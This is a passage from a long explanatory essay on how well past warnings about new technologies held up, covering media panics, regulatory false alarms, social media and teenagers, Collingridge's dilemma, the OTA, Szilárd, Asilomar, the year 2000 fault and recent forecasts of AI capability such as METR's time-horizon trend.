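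Hardly anyone now worries about radio drama, and Orben suggests that many parents would be delighted if their children chose it over their phones. But this doesn't prove Preston wrong. Crime dramas may have made children nervous, or nervous children may have sought them out, but people lost interest in the question before anyone settled it. The cycle describes how public attention moves and doesn't show whether a fear was justified.

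*What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that people are less likely to believe a technology corrupts the young if they grew up with it. People may therefore fear a harmless technology because it is new, or overlook a real harm because it is familiar. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes how privacy worries rose and then faded for technologies from early portable cameras to drones. Cameras can still record people without their consent, so people may have got used to the harm.

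### Arguments that fit any technology

In 2007 the Dutch scholars Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip studied the debate over nanotechnology, which works with materials on the scale of billionths of a metre. Some observers had complained that when officials consulted the public about nanotechnology, people raised worries that could apply to any technology. Swierstra and Rip treated this as a finding and described the standard moves on each side:

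- **Novelty.** Promoters announce a revolution to attract money. Critics reply that nobody can know the effects of something so new, and promoters then say that it isn't really new.
- **Precedent.** Promoters point out that exhaust fumes already contain tiny particles. Critics answer that perhaps people should worry about exhaust fumes too.
- **Changing morals.** Promoters expect people to get used to the technology, as they did to contraception and test-tube babies. Critics fear exactly that, because each step may make a worse one acceptable.

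Either side could make these moves without any evidence about the particular technology, so a regulator learns little from them about how dangerous it is. But the same debate shows how a stock fear can become useful. In the late 1990s a few people warned that nanoparticles might damage health, on very limited evidence and by analogy with asbestos. The debate turned bitter in 2003, when a campaign group called for a halt to production. After the insurance company Swiss Re published a report on the risks in 2004, the question became respectable, and governments paid for research and began to consider regulation. By then toxicologists could test a mechanism for the harm, since very small particles can react more readily and cross barriers inside the body.

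### When an unoriginal fear is right

A fear may recur because its cause persists. Companies can make money from personal data whatever technology collects it, and swindlers will use any means of communication that reaches their victims. A forecast based on such a fact can be right about one technology after another. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* gives the example of blackmail, an old crime that people can now commit with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings).

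Some of the most accurate warnings about older technologies weren't among the fears that recur with each new medium. Engineers foresaw that wireless stations would interfere with each other, a problem nobody had feared with novels or films, and Willis Ware warned of break-ins on shared computers. Their warnings were more accurate than the recurring fears because they understood how the technology worked.

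Two of the oldest fears about children can serve as a test of the stock warnings.

**The fear that media would take up more and more of children's time came true.** In the 1930s, according to Wartella, American teenagers spent about 10 hours a week on radio, films and concerts. About fifty years later, Orben reports, children watched more than 14 hours of television a week. A 2015 survey by the charity Common Sense Media put entertainment media at about nine hours a day for teenagers, or 63 a week, and six hours a day for children aged 8 to 12. The surveys covered different ages, and the 2015 survey counted an hour of music and games at the same time as two hours, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain a sixfold rise among teenagers. The rise does not by itself show harm, and early television, at least, does not seem to have lowered children's test scores.

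**Stories about crime will turn children into criminals.** Critics have said this about films, radio, comics, television and video games. Games are a useful test because violent ones became popular while youth crime was falling. American police made fewer than half as many juvenile arrests for violent crime in 2019 as in 1994. Crime has many causes, so the decline can't rule out a small effect, but it does rule out the wave of violence some critics expected.

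Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, adds that most studies once seemed to link violent games with aggression, but that newer studies, in which researchers committed to a method before seeing the data, did not find the effect. The American Psychological Association still sees a small link with milder behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but says there is too little evidence to blame games for violence. Legal restrictions don't explain why the predicted crime wave never happened, because in 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent games to minors. The warning about violent crime was therefore a false alarm.

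The forecast about time depended only on children continuing to enjoy entertainment and companies continuing to profit from their attention, while the forecast about crime depended on a game outweighing the influence of parents, friends, school and the law. In the 1982 videotex report, too, the more accurate forecasts were mostly those based on people behaving as usual. A planner could sort the recurring fears by whether they depend on people changing their usual behavior, although a few cases can't show how reliable this method is.

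### Counting the false alarms

Critics of regulation often say that governments waste effort on dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 health and environmental cases that other writers had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

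Only four cases passed. The full list of 88 breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
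| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were a disease of American maize in 1971, the swine flu scare of 1976 and restrictions on treating food with radiation. The US government set aside $135 million for swine flu vaccine and vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccination programme caused some deaths.

Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this underestimates false alarms because Hansen and Tickner left out 11 fears that no government acted on. Some of these were false alarms in the ordinary sense, such as the claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism and that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. But another was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure many women. Counting all 11 would give a maximum of 15 false alarms, compared with 28 real risks.

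Some of the uncertain cases may also have turned out to be false alarms since 2013. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization concluded that mobile phones probably don't cause brain cancer.

The 88 cases came from writers who were looking for overreactions, so the count can't give a false-alarm rate for warnings in general. It does show that such writers are often wrong, since nearly a third of their examples were real dangers. Hansen and Tickner would need a sample of ordinary warnings to support their claim that the fear of false positives is "misplaced".

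The results also may not apply to media and computing. Only two of the 88 cases, mobile phones and computer screens, concern these technologies, and both are about physical health. A toxicologist can give animals different doses of saccharin and count the tumours, and saccharin has not changed since 1977. Researchers who study a popular app can't easily find similar people who have never used it, and the company may redesign it before they finish. People also disagree about whether some of its effects are harms. Finally, governments have seldom regulated media because of these fears, so many false alarms about media could not count as regulatory false positives.

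### Social media and adolescents

Experts still disagree about whether social media harms teenagers. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case that it does in his 2024 book, *The Anxious Generation*. According to *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026), Haidt argues that phone-based childhood replaced play-based childhood between about 2010 and 2015, and that this was the primary cause of a rise in anxiety, depression, self-harm and suicide among adolescents, particularly girls. Grimes and Ohakpougwu side with his critics, who reply that the evidence is mostly correlational, the effects are tiny and trends in other countries don't fit his account.

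In a national survey, the share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 47% in 2019, before the pandemic. Some of the strongest evidence that social media can cause such distress comes from Facebook's early years. Facebook opened at different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so researchers could compare students with and without it, much as others had compared cities with and without television. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin reported in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But these students were older than most of the teenagers in Haidt's argument, and they used Facebook before smartphones became common.

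Newer research supports a narrower version of the fear. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a study that followed more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. Compulsive social media use and symptoms of depression appeared to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls. The researchers found no such cycle for anxiety.

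The sceptics' best evidence concerns how much time teenagers spend online. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. *Social media and young people’s mental health* (Pedro, 2026) cites a Swedish study that followed more than 3,000 young people for five years. Time on social media did not predict their later mental health once the researchers allowed for differences at the start. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) also describes the link as weak, and Ferguson calls it "basically zero" after adjusting for personality, family and school.

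Outside research journals, the argument is more heated. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents two large studies as proof that the panic over social media "doesn't hold up". According to Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026), Haidt counts recent court verdicts against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as support for the case against social media. But a verdict shows what persuaded a jury, and it is weaker evidence of harm than a well-designed study.

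The two sides' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. Two teenagers can spend the same number of hours online while only one feels unable to stop, so compulsive use may matter even if time does not. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose social media lowers the well-being of one user in 20 by one standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected. The average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, which a sceptic could reasonably call negligible. But in a country with 20 million teenage users, a million would be much worse off. Pedro describes a study by Alva Tang and colleagues of about 10,000 young people. It suggests that cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own attention and behaviour, may help explain the link with depression.

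The forecast that social media would harm some adolescents is therefore probably true, though it predicts only a general kind of outcome. Haidt's claim that social media is the primary cause of the rise in distress remains unproven. The list of recurring fears also did better than specialists on addiction. Preston had raised that fear about radio in 1941, but the predictions in the 2004 survey of internet experts left it out.

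Orben now argues that research on such harms is too slow to be useful. In a 2025 article in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University describe how the delay sustains itself. Technology companies leave much of the safety research to independent scientists, who have little money and limited access to company data. Good evidence therefore arrives late, and governments struggle to regulate without it, which gives the companies even less reason to pay for research.

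Orben and Matias propose public registries where people could report harms, as drivers and officials already report car crashes. They also want researchers to start testing remedies before proving that a harm exists, with a lower standard of evidence for companies that obstruct independent research. This would mean acting on more false alarms, which may be acceptable when the remedy is minor, such as trying a different design on some users. Australia and several other countries have barred children under 16 from social media, and young people will lose much more from that if the fear turns out to be wrong.

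## What early warnings achieved

Orben and Matias want researchers to test remedies early because good evidence of harm tends to arrive after a technology has become popular. A correct forecast of harm is useful only if someone can act on it in time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, based a general argument on this problem in 1980.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that control "has become costly and slow".

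Collingridge's remedy was to keep technologies easy to correct, rather than to forecast better. He assumed people would always make mistakes about technology, so he preferred options that let them discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he distrusted: long construction times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

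An invented example shows how the remedy works. A city can buy one large power station for $900 million or ten small ones for $100 million each, and it will abandon either design if a serious fault appears. A fault would waste $900 million with the large station, but only $200 million with the small ones if it appeared after two were running. If no fault appears, the small stations cost $100 million more. If the chance of a fault is *p*, the expected waste is 900*p* for the large station and 200*p* + 100(1 − *p*) for the small ones, in millions of dollars. The small stations therefore have the lower expected waste whenever *p* is above 12.5%. The city doesn't need to know what the fault will be, but it does need a rough estimate of *p*. Collingridge distrusted such probabilities because they hide how little anyone knows about a new technology.

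Genus and Stirling think many who cite Collingridge miss this. They reviewed writing on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that asks scientists to consider the effects of their work in advance. Its supporters often quote the dilemma and propose to overcome it with more reflection by researchers and earlier public consultation. Collingridge wanted decisions to be small and reversible, and he wanted the people affected by a technology to share power over them. He also thought people could learn from past decisions about similar technologies even when they knew little about the new one.

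The remedy has limits. Genus and Stirling admit that gradual change is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may need fast, large-scale action. Firms racing to improve one design also have little reason to maintain alternatives. Networks are hard to keep correctable too, as Bellovin found with the internet's shared rules for exchanging data.

### Unknown, or known and ignored?

People recognized several harms of radio, computing and the internet early, contrary to the information half of Collingridge's dilemma. Engineers described wireless interference more than a decade before Congress regulated it, and Willis Ware described break-ins while shared computers were still new. In these cases, people lacked the authority or motive to act on what they knew. But Collingridge was right about other harms. No early forecaster in the record expected television to reduce voting, and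 the internet experts of 2004 were not asked about teenagers' mental health.

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, offers an explanation. A new technology can do harm through an old mechanism, and then people can understand the harm before they understand the technology. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists already know what the exhaust will contain. Parson, a professor of environmental law, sorts risks by how much people know about them and how easily they can control them:

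| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism | Good | Possible, though often late | Pollution from burning fuel |
| Complex system with rare disasters | Limited | Strong, because a few expert organisations run it | Civil aviation |
| Research that might itself cause a catastrophe | Very poor | Strong, because funders can stop it | Recombinant DNA |
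| Newly discovered mechanism | Arrives late | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Poor | Weak, because millions of people make the choices | Smartphones and adolescents |
| Loosely defined group of technologies | Poor | Weak, because rules hit the wrong targets | Nanotechnology |

Parson developed these types mainly from environmental and safety risks, but they fit the media and computing cases fairly well. Interference, junk mail and break-ins had familiar mechanisms, while the harms of social media depended on how people responded.

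The types also suggest that a technology can be controlled despite poor knowledge. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, yet Parson counts it as a success. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, so they added several layers of protection. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer. By comparison, air pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge such rare events, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material for weapons remain serious problems.

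Existing information can also fail to reach the people who make decisions. Collingridge's example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. When one expert dominates a field, regulators may never hear the warning in a form they find credible.

Even a credible warning may not prompt action. Andrews (2024), in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, points out that somebody has often anticipated an unintended harm, as when a doctor prescribes a painkiller and warns the patient that it causes drowsiness. But courts usually require evidence that harm has occurred, and legislators tend to wait for public pressure. This avoids spending money on false alarms but delays action when a warning is correct.

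Parson proposes that officials take disciplined speculation seriously, including speculation about how people might want to use a new capability. Officials would also impose some controls before the evidence was firm, and loosen or tighten them as they learned more. Parson admits that this would move power from elected politicians to technical agencies.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the most ambitious attempt to give a government early warning. Congress created it in 1972 to provide early indications of the good and bad effects of technology. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before Congress stopped funding it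 in 1995.

The best evidence on how Congress used this work comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's own review, *Policy analysis at OTA* (1993), for which five employees reviewed 18 of the agency's reports and collected the opinions of congressional staff and outside experts. Nearly everyone thought the agency was the best of its kind, or close to it. But most of the staff then working in Congress had time to read only the summaries, and eight of the 18 reports had no index. Staff also complained that full reports took too long when Congress was about to legislate. Several participants in a 2018 workshop said that a report could take 18 months or more.

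The agency's own managers chose the 18 reports, which may have biased the results in its favor. More importantly, the reviewers assessed whether the reports were readable, objective and prompt, not whether their warnings came true. Supporters credit the OTA with shaping laws on energy, health and the environment, but a law that cites a report might have passed without it.

One of the most damaging disputes for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was about a capability. In the 1980s, an OTA study cast doubt on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's planned shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, accused some of the staff of political bias. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress, later replied that the agency had simply seen that the technology would not work as its supporters claimed. The United States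 never built the shield, but some Republicans still considered the OTA partisan.

Other organisations do not appear to have done the same work as the agency, despite the claims of those who closed it. The Government Accountability Office, which took over part of the role, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* reports that more than a dozen national legislatures in other countries have offices modelled on the OTA.

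An advisory office can describe a harm but can't make anyone prevent it. Three other warnings came from people who tried to change what their colleagues were doing.

### Szilárd and the secrecy of fission

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, a refugee in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each could split more atoms, and the energy would multiply. He applied for a patent in 1934. In 1936 he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep it secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than any in existence.

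Szilárd was right about the kind of weapon and roughly right about its power, but wrong about the mechanism. Alex Wellerstein, a historian who writes The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, examined the patent and found that it described neither a bomb nor a workable reactor. It relied on reactions in carbon and beryllium and on particles that nobody had observed. Szilárd did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, so Wellerstein thinks physicists of the time could reasonably have ignored him. Szilárd gave up for a while. He wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent, but reinstated it five weeks later, after hearing that German chemists had split uranium.

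*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a 1935 letter in which Szilárd had already proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think action premature until it was too late, a dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

The plan nearly worked in 1939. Szilárd and Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, found that splitting uranium released about two neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Leading British physicists promised to help. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already published part of the result, refused to wait. The French doubted that everyone would keep such an agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to rivals. They had also read a press release that wrongly said Americans had announced the same discovery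 in February.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the article convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Szilárd had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactor design, and Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could slow them in a reactor without stopping the reaction. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, rejected carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained enough of. By the summer of 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing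 them.

Secrecy of this kind depended heavily on understanding the capability, because censors had to know which results mattered. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, a bomb material, because they had not seen its connection with fission.

Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know whether anyone had successfully prepared for a new danger years in advance. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. The patent achieved nothing. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up does not seem to be the reason American work later sped up. Szilárd most feared a German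 bomb, which Germany never built, though German mistakes explain this better than his secrecy does. The wider harm happened anyway when the United States used two bombs against Japan in 1945.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

The scientists who worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, had much more power over the research. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but stopped after a colleague objected that the bacteria might escape and infect people.

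According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a new method in 1973 made it possible to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on some experiments, and every laboratory complied. In February 1975 scientists from many countries met at Asilomar in California, ended the pause and agreed on safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made its version of the rules a condition of its grants.

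The warning described a class of harm and some possible mechanisms, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer, but gave no severity or date. It depended on an existing capability, so nobody had to forecast one. The uncertainty was in the biology. One scientist reasoned that altered organisms would compete poorly with natural ones, while others imagined what might happen if a modified gut bacterium spread around the world. Several participants called the risks speculative, and three past or future Nobel laureates voted against the organisers' statement.

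No epidemic followed, but the rules probably do not explain this. The NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the research. If ordinary recombinant organisms had been very dangerous, accidents should have become more common as the rules weakened and laboratories multiplied. The original fear was therefore probably a false alarm for most experiments. Parson notes that the scientists could not have known this in 1975, and that one could call their decision to continue a gamble that happened to succeed.

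Overestimating the danger of recombinant DNA did little harm. The full pause lasted about seven months, and Berg thinks the attention to laboratory safety was one of Asilomar's most important results. Many newcomers were handling dangerous natural viruses without adequate precautions, so physical barriers were useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

The organisers narrowed the problem by excluding biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. They treated safety mainly as keeping organisms inside the laboratory. Marken points out in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that this approach does not work for crops and microbes that people intend to release.

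### The year 2000 fault

The warning about the year 2000 was far more specific. Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900. Bob Bemer, who had helped design a standard code for computer text, warned about the problem in print in 1971. Few employers did anything until the 1990s. The consultant Peter de Jager helped change this with "Doomsday 2000", a 1993 article in the trade newspaper Computerworld.

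Forecasters knew the mechanism and exact date of the Year 2000 problem but not its severity, because few organisations had a complete list of their programs or knew which ones depended on dates. They did not need to forecast capabilities, since the faulty programs already existed and engineers could test them by setting a computer's clock forward. Some programs failed before 2000. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

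The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 problem. A 1998 law limited companies' legal liability to encourage them to share what they learned about fixing it. Programmers searched old code, rewrote the dates and tested the results, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The economist John Quiggin observed that countries that spent little, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems, as did many small businesses that had made no preparations. This is good evidence against the predictions of general collapse, but weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary, because those countries and businesses often used packaged software that suppliers had already corrected and relied less on old programs written for a single organisation. They could also fix minor faults afterwards.

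Important faults that remained could cause harm. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

The New Year was therefore quiet partly because of repairs and partly because the forecasts had been exaggerated. Leon Kappelman's 1999 warning about billing and payroll programs should not be counted as simply wrong, because companies were repairing those programs. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was necessary.

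### What made a warning useful

Three cases cannot establish a rule, especially since people remember them because somebody acted. But they differ from the neglected warnings in several ways.

People acted more readily when they would suffer the harm themselves. A company that ignored the date fault might be unable to pay its staff or bill its customers. Radio amateurs who drowned out distress calls were in no danger themselves. When companies ran shared computers, much of the harm from a break-in could fall on the people whose records they held.

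It also helped if a few people could enforce a decision. The NIH could refuse money to a laboratory that broke the Asilomar rules. Szilárd could only ask other physicists to cooperate, and his first plan collapsed when one group refused. Breit did better a year later because nearly all important American physics papers passed through a few editors.

To have an effect, a warning had to identify something people could change. Szilárd's 1934 patent could not, because he didn't know which element or reaction was dangerous. By 1940 he could point to a single measurement of carbon. For the year 2000 fault, a programmer could find the lines of code that caused it.

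Acting on poor evidence was easier to justify when people had little to lose if they were wrong. Biologists at Asilomar paused some experiments for a few months and accepted rules that the NIH could later relax. Joliot's group, by contrast, thought that by staying silent they might lose both a discovery and the money to develop it.

A warning's deadline seems to matter less than one might expect. Bemer's 1971 warning and de Jager's 1993 warning had the same deadline, but most organisations started work only when it was a few years away.

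## Artificial intelligence: forecasts of capability and of harm, 1950–2026

### Early forecasts that claimed too much

AI was the one use of computers whose forecasters set firm dates in the 1950s and missed nearly all of them. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon, the computer scientist Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a program that could prove theorems in logic. Simon and Newell then announced what computers would do within ten years. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that they made the predictions at a meeting in 1957 and published them in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the text:

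- **Chess:** A computer would be world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 30 years late.
- **Mathematics:** A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program by William McCune solved a problem in algebra that had been open for six decades, although a person had posed it.
- **Music:** Critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. This depends too much on the choice of critics to grade.
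- **Psychology:** Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. They never did.

Simon and Newell based their dates on a few working programs and the apparent pace of research. Unlike Gordon Moore, they had no measured trend to extend. Simon went further in a 1965 book, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. This prediction had plainly failed by 1985. (*The Logic Theorist and its children*, a history of the program, dates the prediction to the late 1960s.)

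### Recent forecasts that claimed too little

By the 2020s many forecasters were making the opposite mistake. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 questions that had been settled, out of 172. Four of them concerned AI test scores, and on each one both groups had thought the actual result unlikely:

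| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four unlikely results in a row suggest that the forecasters made a mistake, although one alone would not prove it. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four occurring would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts'. They were not independent, because the same advances raised all the scores, so one wrong belief about the pace of AI could explain most of the error.

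The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

In surveys, AI researchers have predicted some milestones too late and others too early. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when machines would reach various milestones. The median researcher expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which it could do by 2023. The median researcher also expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for American undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model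 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. But the researchers also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and robots were still much slower then.

Their longer forecasts were unstable. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, 2,778 researchers put the date at 2047. In the same survey, the date for automating every occupation was 2116, although a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

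### Task lengths and the trend behind them

Since 2025, the nonprofit METR has published a trend closer to Moore's line. It tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon of a public model was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

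But the doubling time has not been constant. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. A horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the oldest rate and tenfold at the latest, so a forecaster who extends the trend still has to guess which rate will hold.

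In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's November result of 27 hours is closer to the January forecast. The comparison is rough, since METR changed its tasks in between and Cotra had doubted that anyone could build tasks long enough to measure the true figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that variations in the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size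 would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Increasing the time horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

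Two groups of forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the evidence of November 2026. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic had sped up to about twice its historical rate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The AI Futures Project had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far exceed human ability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the speed-up due to AI "very unexpected" and calculated that it was five months ahead of their scenario. They all moved their forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027.

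Eleven days later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts were far too high. OpenAI and Google had released data on the tasks that AI completes inside their companies. Naam calculated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, both ratios were above 110. The two findings can both be right, because a company can speed up its research by giving AI many short tasks. But they show how little agreement there is even about what current systems can do.

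### Why an overall trend does not reveal the next ability

Even a perfect forecast of an average score would leave out most of what a safety planner wants to know. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, using the example of language models, which learn to predict text. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as its builders add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved three-digit addition problems less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version solved 8% of them, and the 175-billion version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, since a day's temperature is harder to predict than a season's average.

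Average performance on a test can be predictable even when performance on individual tasks is not. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and models pass each task only once they reach a certain size. If those sizes are evenly spaced, the average score rises in a straight line, by one point at each step. We can use that line to predict that models will pass one more task at the next step, but not which one.

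Part of the abruptness comes from how researchers score models. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden abilities looked gradual once researchers scored each step instead of the whole task.

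Newer work has made some of these jumps predictable. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) combined results from many existing models and found smooth curves where earlier studies, with only a few models each, had found sudden jumps. It often predicted where performance would rise sharply, using only models that did slightly better than chance. But this method needs a test for the ability and some models that have begun to pass it. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out that developers may not know a model has an ability until someone types the right request.

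The models of 2026 are just as uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that Epoch AI, a research institute, builds from many benchmarks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke the scores down and found that Astra, despite its higher overall score, trailed Fable in software, 164 to 167.

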